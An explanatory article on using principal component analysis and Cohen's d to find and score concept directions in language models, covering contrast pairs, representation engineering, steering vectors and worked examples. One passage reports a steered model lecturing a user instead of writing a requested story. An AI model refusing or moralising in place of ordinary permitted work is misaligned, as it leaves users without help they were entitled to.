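# Principal component analysis and Cohen's d for finding concept directions in language models

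## Hidden states, directions and the two statistics

Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) and Cohen's d to look for a line through a language model's internal space that corresponds to a concept, such as fear, honesty or reasoning. They can then use the line to measure the concept in new text or to push the model's output towards or away from it. PCA finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two groups of measurements, divided by the spread within the groups. Here the points are the model's internal vectors for a collection of texts, and the two groups are texts that carry the concept and neutral texts.

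### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes information between them and outputs an updated vector for each token. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state, also called an activation. Llama 3 8B, an openly released model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states.

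To compare texts, a researcher needs one vector per text. A common choice is the hidden state of the last token. In most language models, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of personality traits in two open models, uses the last token but takes its vectors from inside each layer rather than from the layer's output. The alternative is to average over tokens. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) does this for behaviours such as backtracking, where a model abandons one approach to a problem and tries another. Backtracking occupies a stretch of text, so the study averages the hidden states over that stretch and the token just before it, where the switch begins.

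The choice matters because the last token may be a full stop, whose hidden state has more to do with what comes next than with what the text was about. Averaging over a long passage, however, dilutes a concept that only a few words express.

Either way, N texts give one table per layer, with N rows and, for Llama 3 8B, 4,096 columns. With 200 texts, each table has about 20 times as many columns as rows.

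### Concepts as directions

A direction in this space is a vector of length one. The projection of a hidden state onto a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. In three dimensions, for example, projecting the hidden state (2, 1, 3) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Projection turns the thousands of numbers in a hidden state into a single score, and researchers hope that for the right direction this score tracks the concept.

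Researchers look for concept directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. It grew out of work on word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", suggesting that a single direction represented gender. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also cites evidence from linear probes, which are weighted sums of a hidden state's coordinates that researchers fit to predict a property of the text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

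*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the hypothesis a compact form: a hidden state h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present,

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If this is right, subtracting the average hidden state of the neutral texts from the average hidden state of the concept texts should recover the concept. Everything the two sets have in common cancels, leaving the concept's vector and anything else that differs between the sets, so the choice of neutral texts is important. The result is called the mean difference, and dividing it by its length gives a direction.

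Some datasets have no natural neutral set. Venhoff and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset (including the concept texts) from the concept average. In the simplest case, where a share p of the texts carries the concept, the result is (1 − p) times the ordinary mean difference, so it is shorter but points the same way.

The sum is still a hypothesis, and its strong form, that all features are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in addition problems lie along a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to dispute. The survey points out that it is also hard to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*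 (2026) likewise concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% with the same model and board. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. The same seems appropriate for a concept direction, which belongs to one model at one layer and is defined partly by the texts that produced it.

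Researchers can also use a direction to intervene on a model. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model runs, then check whether the output changes. This replaces h with h + αu, where u is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Venhoff and colleagues did this with their backtracking vector in three smaller models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On 50 tasks not used to find the vector, adding it made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

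### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from the table of hidden states and proceeds in four steps.

1. Centre the data. Compute the average row and subtract it from every row, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = X₀ᵀX₀ / N, where X₀ is the centred table. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, and each of the others measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together. For Llama 3 8B this matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.
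3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the unit vectors u that C stretches without turning, so that Cu = λu for some number λ, the eigenvalue.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and read off the explained variance, which for each one is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The third step works because the variance of the projections onto any unit vector u is uᵀCu. This variance is largest when u is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and it then equals that eigenvalue. That eigenvector is the first principal component, or PC1. Each later component has the largest variance among all directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. With N texts, at most N − 1 components have nonzero variance, so 200 texts vary along at most 199 of the 4,096 components.

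PCA is popular because a few components often capture most of the variance. According to *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, which applies PCA to genetic data, it is not unusual for the first two components to capture over 95% of it. Two numbers per sample can then replace the whole row of data.

PCA does not use the labels, so shuffling them leaves PC1 unchanged. PC1 can therefore miss the concept, as an invented example with two coordinates shows. The first coordinate tracks the length of a text and the second tracks the concept. Two neutral texts sit at (1, 0) and (9, 0), and two concept texts at (1, 2) and (9, 2). The average of all four is (5, 1). The variance is 16 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no covariance between them. PC1 is therefore the length axis, and it explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. The concept texts and the neutral texts have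 the same average along PC1. The second component separates them perfectly but explains only 6% of the variance.

The sign of a component is arbitrary too. If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, and different software may return either. PCA does not use labels, but the researcher needs them to check which texts lie at each end of PC1 before calling one end "fear" and the other "neutral".

### Cohen's d

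Cohen's d requires a direction and labels. Project every text onto the direction, and let m₁ and m₂ be the average projections of the concept texts and the neutral texts. Then

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

where s is the within-class spread, the standard deviation of the projections inside one set, pooled over both:

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts, and s₁² and s₂² are the two sample variances. Some authors divide by a different measure of spread, so their values of d are not comparable with these.

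Suppose that five concept texts have projections of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and five neutral texts have projections of 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The averages are 7 and 4, so the gap is 3. The squared deviations from the average sum to 20 in the concept set and 12 in the neutral set, so s² = (20 + 12) / 8 = 4 and s = 2. The averages are therefore d = 3 / 2 = 1.5 standard deviations apart. Doubling every projection would double both the gap and s, leaving d unchanged. This is useful for hidden states because their coordinates have no natural unit and their typical size varies from layer to layer.

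Cohen's d measures the size of the gap, while statistical significance also depends on the number of texts. With 1,000 texts on each side, even a d of 0.1 passes the usual 5% test. Zheng and colleagues, who had 1,000 pairs of texts for each personality trait, used a d above 0.8 as a filter and described it as a criterion of statistical significance, but it is much stricter than a significance test at that sample size.

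Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He drew his examples from behavioural research and everyday human differences. The difference in average height between girls of 15 and 16 was a small effect, and the difference between girls of 14 and 18 was a medium one. He meant the labels for fields that had no better yardstick, and he expected effects in new areas to be small because researchers there tend to have poor experimental control and noisy measurements. Neither condition describes work on language models very well, because the same text yields the same hidden state on every run, apart from rounding, and the researcher often writes or selects both sets of texts. Calling the d of a concept direction "large" on Cohen's scale is therefore a weak claim.

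### What a given d looks like

Cohen's d is more informative when translated into how much the two sets of projections overlap. The easystats statistical software documentation gives formulas for this in *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*, assuming that both sets follow normal curves with equal spread. The share of one curve that lies under the other is 2Φ(−|d|/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve below x. The chance that a random concept text scores above a random neutral text is Φ(d/√2). In machine learning, this chance is called the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is 0.5 for a direction that ranks texts no better than chance and 1 for one that ranks every concept text above every neutral text.

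| Cohen's d | Overlap of the two curves | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 45% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.998 |

At Cohen's "large", then, more than two thirds of each curve still lies under the other, and a researcher who picked the higher-scoring text of a random pair as the concept text would be wrong 29% of the time. At the other end of the table the AUROC has almost nowhere left to go, while d can keep rising without limit. (Cohen's own tables give 47% non-overlap for a d of 0.8, which looks like a contradiction. He divided by the area that the two curves cover jointly, and the table above divides by the area of one.)

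Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen’s d*, gives a formula for converting an AUROC back to d. In this formula, d is √2 times the point on the standard normal curve with an area equal to the AUROC to its left. The formula assumes that the two groups have equal variances. A researcher who has the projections can calculate the AUROC without this assumption by counting pairs. The example with ten texts has 25 pairs of one concept text and one neutral text. The concept text scores higher in 21 pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 21.5/25 = 0.86. The table gives the same value for a d of 1.5, though with only five texts in each group, such a close match is partly luck.

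### A direction and its grade

Papers often report the two statistics together, but PCA produces a direction, while Cohen's d measures how well a given direction separates two labelled groups. That direction can come from PCA, from the mean difference or from a random number generator. Zheng and colleagues used the mean difference as the steering vector, then used d to help select which of its coordinates to keep, treating each coordinate as a direction. They used PCA only for a plot, in which texts high and low in a trait formed separate clusters from the twelfth layer of Llama 3 8B onwards. Other researchers use PC1 as the concept direction. Because PCA does not use the labels, that direction can have any d, including zero, as the length axis does in the example with four texts.

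## The case for taking the first principal component as the concept direction

PC1 may not separate the two sets of texts, so researchers who use it as the concept direction try to build texts in which little except the concept varies. If the texts share a template and differ only in how much fear they express, fear should account for most of the variance in the hidden states, and PC1 should lie close to the fear direction. The method doesn't require training a classifier, and its purest version doesn't require labeling the texts either.

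Working without labels is most useful for concepts that people cannot label reliably. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, asked whether a language model represents a statement as true even when human evaluators cannot check it, and so cannot label it reliably. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, add that unlabelled texts carry no annotation bias, which they consider important for reading representations that go beyond human knowledge.

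### From contrast pairs to control vectors

Burns and colleagues turned each yes-no question into a contrast pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then took the difference within each pair, found PC1 of these differences, and answered each question according to whether its difference had a positive or negative projection onto PC1.

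The subtraction removes the effect of the word but not the effect of truth, because the correct answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Suppose that the difference for question i is w + sᵢt plus noise, where w is the effect of the word, t is the effect of truth, and sᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers, so the sᵢ average to about zero, and subtracting the averages removes w and leaves sᵢt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the intuition that truth should then be the most prominent contrast left, but warns that any other feature that differs within the pairs, such as a random word, also survives the subtraction.

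Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this PCA method answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted so that both options came up equally often, gave 67.2%. Burns and colleagues' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a direction so that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" being true add up to one. It reached 71.2%, about a point more than PCA. A classifier trained on labels reached 83.7%.

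Much of CCS's accuracy may itself come from favouring directions of high variance. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that much of the accuracy comes from contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested CCS on Llama 2 7B by removing parts of its training objective, which rewards both consistency (probabilities that add up to one) and confidence. On five datasets where CCS worked well, training for confidence alone still gave 81–100% accuracy, compared with 60–70% for consistency alone. The reward for confidence favours directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, which are the leading principal components.

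Zou and colleagues extended the approach from truth to concepts such as morality, risk and emotion. Their method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps.

1. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept. For happiness, the template presents a scenario and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is".
2. Record the hidden state of the last token, where the model is about to state how much of the concept is present.
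3. Pair the texts, subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, normalise the differences and take their PC1, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector.

The researchers use the template to make the concept vary strongly at the token where they measure it. For a behaviour such as honesty, they instead give the model the same text with two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person, and record hidden states throughout the response. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

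Zou and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary prompting on five question-answering benchmarks, giving both methods the same number of examples. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, LAT scored 59.2% on OpenbookQA, compared with 48.4% for prompting, and 65.7% on the harder ARC questions, compared with 59.9%. It was less than two points ahead on two of the other benchmarks. A small fraction of runs did much worse than the average. They attribute this to samples in which PC1 captured a superficial feature of the examples. This failure is to be expected when the examples differ mainly in something other than the concept.

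LAT became a standard technique, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls it foundational. Theia Vogel released repeng, a Python library for making steering directions, which Vogel calls control vectors. Repeng builds on Zou and colleagues' code, according to *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025). Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the faster framework EasySteer, list repeng among popular steering tools.

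### Three ways to set up the table

"PC1 of the concept and neutral texts" can mean at least three things, depending on which vectors go into the PCA. For n matched pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state of the concept text in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the hidden state of the neutral text.

PCA of all hidden states uses the 2n vectors as they are, so it does not need pairs. However, every difference in topic, length or style between the texts adds to the variance, and the concept must account for more variance than each of them for the first component to capture it.

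PCA of pair-centred states first removes whatever the two texts in a pair have in common. The researcher subtracts each pair's midpoint, (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻)/2, from both members. If one pair is about dogs and another is about taxes, this removes most of the difference in topic. The two rows for each pair become dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, where dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻.

PCA of differences uses the n vectors dᵢ themselves. It also removes what each pair has in common, but the result depends on the order of subtraction.

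By default, LAT finds concept directions by applying PCA to the differences between the hidden states of paired texts. Zou and colleagues usually pair unlabelled texts at random. The difference between two independent random draws has twice the covariance matrix of a single draw, and doubling a matrix does not change its eigenvectors. Random pairing therefore gives the same PC1 as PCA on all the hidden states, apart from sampling noise and the effect of normalising the differences. The advantage of pairs comes from matching them, and Zou and colleagues report that differences can give better results when the two texts are similar in everything but the concept.

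### Why half of the differences must be reversed

Let μ be the average of the differences dᵢ. For matched pairs, this equals the difference between the means of the two sets. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the differences, which describes how they vary from pair to pair.

Suppose a researcher subtracts the neutral text's activations from the concept text's in every pair and then runs ordinary PCA on the differences. Centring subtracts the mean difference μ from every row and leaves only the covariance Σ. This removes the part that all the differences share, which is the best candidate for the concept. PC1 is then the direction in which the differences vary most from pair to pair.

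Reversing a random half of the differences solves the problem. Multiply each dᵢ by a sign sᵢ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is now close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. Because sᵢ² = 1, the expected covariance matrix is

E[(sd)(sd)ᵀ] = E[ddᵀ] = μμᵀ + Σ

The variance along a unit vector u is (μ·u)² + uᵀΣu. The first term is largest when u points along μ, and the second when u points along the leading eigenvector of Σ. PC1 maximizes the sum, so it is a compromise between these two directions.

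How close PC1 comes to μ depends on their relative sizes. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ and θ the angle between PC1 and μ. The variance along PC1 is at most ‖μ‖²cos²θ + λ. It must also be at least as large as the variance along μ, which is at least ‖μ‖². Putting these together gives

sin²θ ≤ λ / ‖μ‖²

If ‖μ‖² is ten times λ, the cosine between PC1 and μ is at least √0.9, or about 0.95. If the differences vary equally in all directions, PC1 points exactly along μ, however short μ is.

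Four invented differences show the effect: (2, 2), (4, 2), (2, −2) and (4, −2). Their average is (3, 0), so the concept lies along the first axis. Around that average, the variance is 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. Ordinary PCA therefore returns the second axis as PC1, which explains 80% of the variance but is perpendicular to the mean difference. Reversing the signs of the second and third differences gives (2, 2), (−4, −2), (−2, 2) and (4, −2), which average to zero. The variance is now 9 + 1 = 10 along the first axis and still 4 along the second, so PC1 is the concept direction. But reversal only helps if the mean is long enough relative to the spread. With an average of (1.5, 0) and the same spread, the variances would be 3.25 and 4, and PC1 would be the second axis again. Im and Li's criticism of PCA starts from the fact that the direction of greatest variance can differ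 from that of the mean difference.

Pair-centred states never have this problem. Their table contains half of every difference, once with each sign, so its average is exactly zero and its covariance matrix is (μμᵀ + Σ)/4. Dividing by 4 does not change the eigenvectors, so PC1 is the same as the one the reversed differences give in expectation.

The published methods mostly use differences that point both ways along the concept direction. Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference when they study behaviours. For concepts, they use random pairs, whose differences already point both ways. In Burns and colleagues' contrast pairs, the correct answer determines the sign of each difference. Burns and colleagues also subtract each set's average. With a set of fear texts and a set of neutral texts, this would remove the difference between the two averages, which is the concept itself.

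These details are easier to miss in toolkits. Dialz, Siddique and colleagues' Python library, uses PCA by default and offers the mean difference as an option. Its published formula subtracts in the same order for every pair and finds the direction with the largest sum of squared projections, without centring. This is safe because the matrix is still μμᵀ + Σ. But standard PCA routines, such as scikit-learn's, centre their input automatically, so code that passed them the same unreversed differences would analyse Σ alone. Users of repeng, Dialz or similar tools can check for this by running the tool's PCA step on the four differences above and seeing which axis it returns.

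### Choosing the sign of the result

Reversing differences puts PC1 on the right line but leaves its sign arbitrary. Zou and colleagues compare the projections with labels and multiply PC1 by −1 if necessary. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, one version of their test used 25 labelled examples to choose both the sign and the best layer. Burns and colleagues scored each test set with both signs and kept the better result, so their accuracy could not fall below 50%. They also describe a way to choose the sign without labels, using the logic of statements joined by "and".

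In practice, the method therefore still uses some labels. Choosing the sign leaves little room for overfitting because there are only two options, but choosing the best of several dozen layers leaves more.

When the pairs come from opposite instructions, the researcher knows which instruction produced each text. They can therefore use the mean difference, so PCA is preferable only if it has some advantage besides working without labels.

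### Sentiment

The clearest case in which PC1 finds the right direction comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They filled a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with either positive or negative words. They recorded the hidden state at the adjective and applied PCA to all the hidden states, without pairing them. They also computed the mean difference and three other directions:

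- the line between the centres of two clusters that the k-means algorithm finds without labels
- the weights of a logistic regression, a classifier trained on the labels
- a direction from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction for its effect on the model's output

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine between PC1 and the mean difference was 0.946, an angle of about 19 degrees. A random direction had a cosine of 0.005 with the mean difference. To test whether the directions tracked sentiment in ordinary text, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme projections in a large sample of web pages and had GPT-4 judge whether each was positive or negative. PC1 matched GPT-4's judgment for 81% of the tokens, and the mean difference matched it for 80%.

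They then tested the directions in a larger model, Pythia 1.4B. They ran the model on a text, replaced its hidden states' projection onto the chosen direction with the projection from a text of opposite sentiment, and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped. The table gives the results from the best layer for each direction, both for new adjectives in the template and for phrases from real film reviews.

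| Direction | Cosine with mean difference | Web tokens judged correct | Template reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.946 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Mean difference | 1 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 0.831 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 0.869 | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0.005 | – | 0% | 0.6% |

PC1 is clearly related to sentiment, since a random direction flips almost nothing. But of the five fitted directions, it was the weakest on real reviews and tied for the weakest on the template. It also did worst in a test on 27 negated phrases, such as "don't doubt". The projection at the negated word should change sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, as the model takes the negation into account. It did for 78% of the phrases with PC1, 89% with the mean difference and 100% with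 logistic regression.

Favourable conditions also helped PC1 nearly coincide with the mean difference. All the texts shared one template, the recorded token was the word that carried the sentiment, and in the first layer a hidden state still depends heavily on its own word. The experiment shows that PCA can recover a concept when the texts isolate it this well, but texts about fear or honesty rarely differ in just one or two words.

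### Fast and slow reasoning

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, used longer texts and a less obvious concept. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Lin and colleagues noticed that the shortest workings tended to begin with "To" or "First" and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Making models derived from DeepSeek-R1 begin with "To" shortened their working by a factor of 5.4 at 7 billion parameters and 3.3 at 32 billion.

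They used this trick to collect a fast and a slow solution to each of about 7,500 mathematics problems and kept the roughly 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct. They cut each fast solution after its second step and each slow one at the step that brought it closest to the same length, so that length would not distinguish the two sets. They then took the hidden state of the last token, computed the differences for 4,000 pairs, reversed the sign of half of them and found PC1. They chose the sign of PC1 that made the average projection of the fast-minus-slow differences positive.

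On the remaining 2,000 pairs, PC1 identified the fast member of each pair with close to 100% accuracy in the models' last layers, which is good evidence that the direction generalizes to new problems. Cohen's d may not be equally large, because it includes variation between problems in the within-class spread, while comparing two solutions to the same problem cancels that variation. If the differences within pairs were normally distributed, 99% accuracy would mean that their average was 2.3 times their standard deviation. The openings differ in tone and vocabulary as well as speed, so high accuracy alone does not show which of these PC1 captures.

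Steering gives some reason to think that PC1 captures speed. Lin and colleagues steered four models with PC1 and tested them on mathematics, science and programming problems. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a moderate push towards fast thinking shortened answers by an average of 1,154 tokens, about 15%, and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. A push of the same size towards slow thinking added 1,607 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Strong pushes towards fast thinking lowered accuracy more, by 11 points at the strongest. Steering towards fast thinking still gave accuracy 8 to 11 points higher on average than cutting the reasoning off at a similar length.

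The study's baselines were other ways of shortening or lengthening the reasoning, such as appending the word "Wait", and did not include the mean difference. The average difference along PC1 was evidently large compared with its spread, so the two directions may well have been close. The study therefore supports using PC1 more than it supports preferring PC1 to the mean difference.

Siddique and colleagues' test of Dialz has the same limitation. They used its default PCA setting to steer Mistral 7B away from stereotypes on 150 prompts, and GPT-4o rated how stereotypical the answers were from 1 to 10. For prompts about race, steering lowered the average from 7.1 to 2.2, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 5.0. For prompts about gender, the average was 4.3 with steering and 4.5 with asking. In one example, the steered model lectured the user instead of writing the requested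 story, so some of the improvement may come from refusals.

### When one component is not enough

If PC1 fails, the concept may still lie along a later component. Schouten and Bloem applied Burns and colleagues' method to Llama 2 7B on nine datasets and measured how well each of the first five components separated true from false. They took hidden states at the token containing the answer and at the full stop after it.

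| Dataset | PC1 at the answer | PC1 at the full stop | Best of PC2–PC5 at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 56% | 94% (PC4) |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 51% | 97% (PC2) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 99% | 61% (PC5) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 92% (PC2) |
| Film reviews | 87% | 87% | 53% (PC5) |
| Plausible causes and effects (COPA) | 54% | 49% | 65% (PC5) |

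For cities, PC1 separated the statements nearly perfectly at one token but only at chance level one token to the right, where PC2 separated them almost perfectly. The concept was still there, but something else varied more. A researcher could keep several components, but would need labels to choose the one that matches the concept.

Schouten and Bloem propose a different criterion that also needs no labels. They subtract the variance of the hidden states from the variance of the differences between pairs, which leaves a measure of how consistently the two members of a pair fall on opposite sides of zero. A direction no longer has an advantage just because the hidden states vary along it regardless of which answer the text gives. At the full stop, the top direction by this criterion was 99% accurate for cities and 93% for comparisons and Amazon reviews.

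The eigenvalues also help show how many directions a dataset contains. One eigenvalue far above the rest suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, had two eigenvalues that stood out. The first direction tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, which often differed within a pair. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

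Sometimes researchers want several directions because they vary several things on purpose. Schouten and Bloem varied the country in statements about cities and whether the statements were negated. They found three directions, which corresponded to whether the statement was true, whether it would be true without the negation, and whether it was negated. PC1 alone would have kept only part of this structure.

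A concept can also take different forms in different texts. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, found that harmful requests form clusters in a model's hidden states, so a single direction may suit some clusters better than others. They match clusters in one set of texts to clusters in the other, compute a separate shift for each match, and blend the shifts according to where a new hidden state lies. These shifts mostly vary along a few principal components. Keeping only those components worked as well as or better than keeping all of them in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

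However, more directions do not always help. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues trained DAS to use two or three dimensions instead of one. The share of real reviews it flipped fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three.

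## The case for the mean difference, scored by Cohen's d

A researcher who has collected fear texts and neutral texts already knows which set each text belongs to. Supporters of the mean difference prefer to use these labels directly rather than rely on PC1 to recover the distinction without them. They take the mean difference as the concept direction and score it with Cohen's d. The method requires no training or matched pairs, and the order of subtraction determines the direction's sign.

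### Subtracting the means

Two papers from 2023 were early examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) looked for directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which displayed the behaviour, and made two copies of each, one ending with the letter of that answer and one ending with the other letter. They then averaged the differences between the hidden states at the two letters. The copies are otherwise identical, so the question's topic and wording cancel.

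Averaging the differences can cancel the effect of the answer's letter, which remains within each pair. Let t be the effect of the behaviour and w the effect of ending in "A" rather than "B". The difference is t + w when "A" is the answer that displays the behaviour and t − w when "B" is. If the two cases are equally common, the average is t, however large w is. PCA of the same differences, with half of them reversed, would return the direction of whichever of t and w is longer, assuming they are perpendicular. Panickssery and colleagues saw both effects in their PCA plots. The hidden states separated by letter in every case, but by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

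Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the mean difference on true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They preferred it to logistic regression, which can tilt away from the truth direction when the statements also vary in something unrelated to truth. This happens when the direction of that variation is not perpendicular to the truth direction, because tilting separates the two sets more cleanly. The unrelated property has the same average in both sets, so subtracting the means removes it and leaves the truth direction. In their tests, the mean difference classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression and had more influence on the models' answers.

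### Comparing layers

Every layer has its own mean difference, so a researcher needs some way to compare layers. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, traced seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, through the layers of 35 models, using 250 pairs of texts per concept. Henry's measure of separation is a relative of Cohen's d:

S = ‖m‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂))

Here m is the mean difference, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, and tr (the trace) adds up the variances of all the coordinates. Cohen's d divides by the spread along one direction instead of the spread in all directions combined, as S does, so for sets of equal size the d of the mean difference is at least as large as S, and usually much larger.

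The two measures can also rank layers differently. Suppose the within-class variances are 1 along one axis and 9 along another, and the means are √2 apart. S is 0.45 whatever the direction of the gap between them, but d is 1.41 if the gap lies along the first axis and 0.47 if it lies along the second. Henry acknowledges that the texts can be more separable in one layer than in another with the same S, but chose S because it is stable and easy to compute.

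The separation curve often has several peaks. Henry calls the stretch of layers between two low points a concept allocation zone, and found an average of 2.2 zones per concept in each model. In the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, the main peak ranged from layer 13 for negation to layer 45 for credibility. When a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, the cosine between the mean differences at the two peaks averaged only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, so the choice of layer can change the direction considerably.

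Henry pairs separation with a PCA-based measure called coherence, the share of variance that lies along PC1 when the hidden states from both sets are pooled. If both measures are high, Henry takes PC1 to be the direction that separates the sets. If only coherence is high, PC1 reflects something else. Henry warns that coherence may capture spread within the sets rather than the difference between them. For causation in the 32-layer OPT-2.7B, coherence peaked about a quarter of the way through the model and was already falling by layer 23, where separation had its deep peak.

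The warning applies even when both measures are high. For two sets of equal size, the gap between the means accounts for a share S²/(4 + S²) of the total variance. Credibility had the highest S of the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL, at 1.17, which makes the share about 25%. A property unrelated to credibility could account for more than that. PC1 could then follow that property, and coherence would still be high. The cosine between PC1 and the mean difference is a more direct check.

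Layer profiles also depend on how the researcher reads them. In the first version of the paper, Henry reported that concepts peaked in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 with the average order. Henry could not reproduce this in the second version and found a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation rose to 0.43 when Henry located each concept at its tallest peak rather than in its highest-scoring zone. The second version confirms none of the paper's seven predictions.

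Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the texts. In a larger companion dataset, human raters found that the pairs for moral valence mostly contrasted good with bad, when they should have contrasted moral content with its absence. The resulting direction separates its texts very well but measures the wrong thing, and no separation score can show this.

Other researchers choose the layer by its effect on the model's output. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer in turn and found the largest effects around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, a few layers after refusal first became visible in their plots. Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much each layer's vector would change the next-token prediction, and excluded early layers whose vectors mostly reflected individual words.

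### Ranking neurons

A single coordinate is also a direction, so researchers can compute d for each one and look for those most closely tied to a concept. Zheng and colleagues did this for personality traits, using the 14,336 coordinates, or neurons, in each layer of Llama 3 8B. Each prompt described a person who was high or low in a trait and then asked a question.

At layer 12, 21% of the neurons passed their threshold of 0.8 for agreeableness and 41% passed it for openness, even though Cohen labeled an effect of that size "large". To narrow the selection, they also required a neuron's mean difference to be in the top 0.5% by size, which left about 70 neurons per layer.

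The second filter, which kept the top 0.5% of neurons, almost entirely determined which neurons were selected. In the two cases Zheng and colleagues plotted, at least 96% of those neurons had a d above 0.8, so the d filter removed only 1–4% of them. For a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, they lowered the d threshold to 0.3 because its differences were generally weaker. But d does not depend on the scale of the activations, and a larger share of neurons passed the original threshold in Qwen than in Llama, 40% on average compared with 29%.

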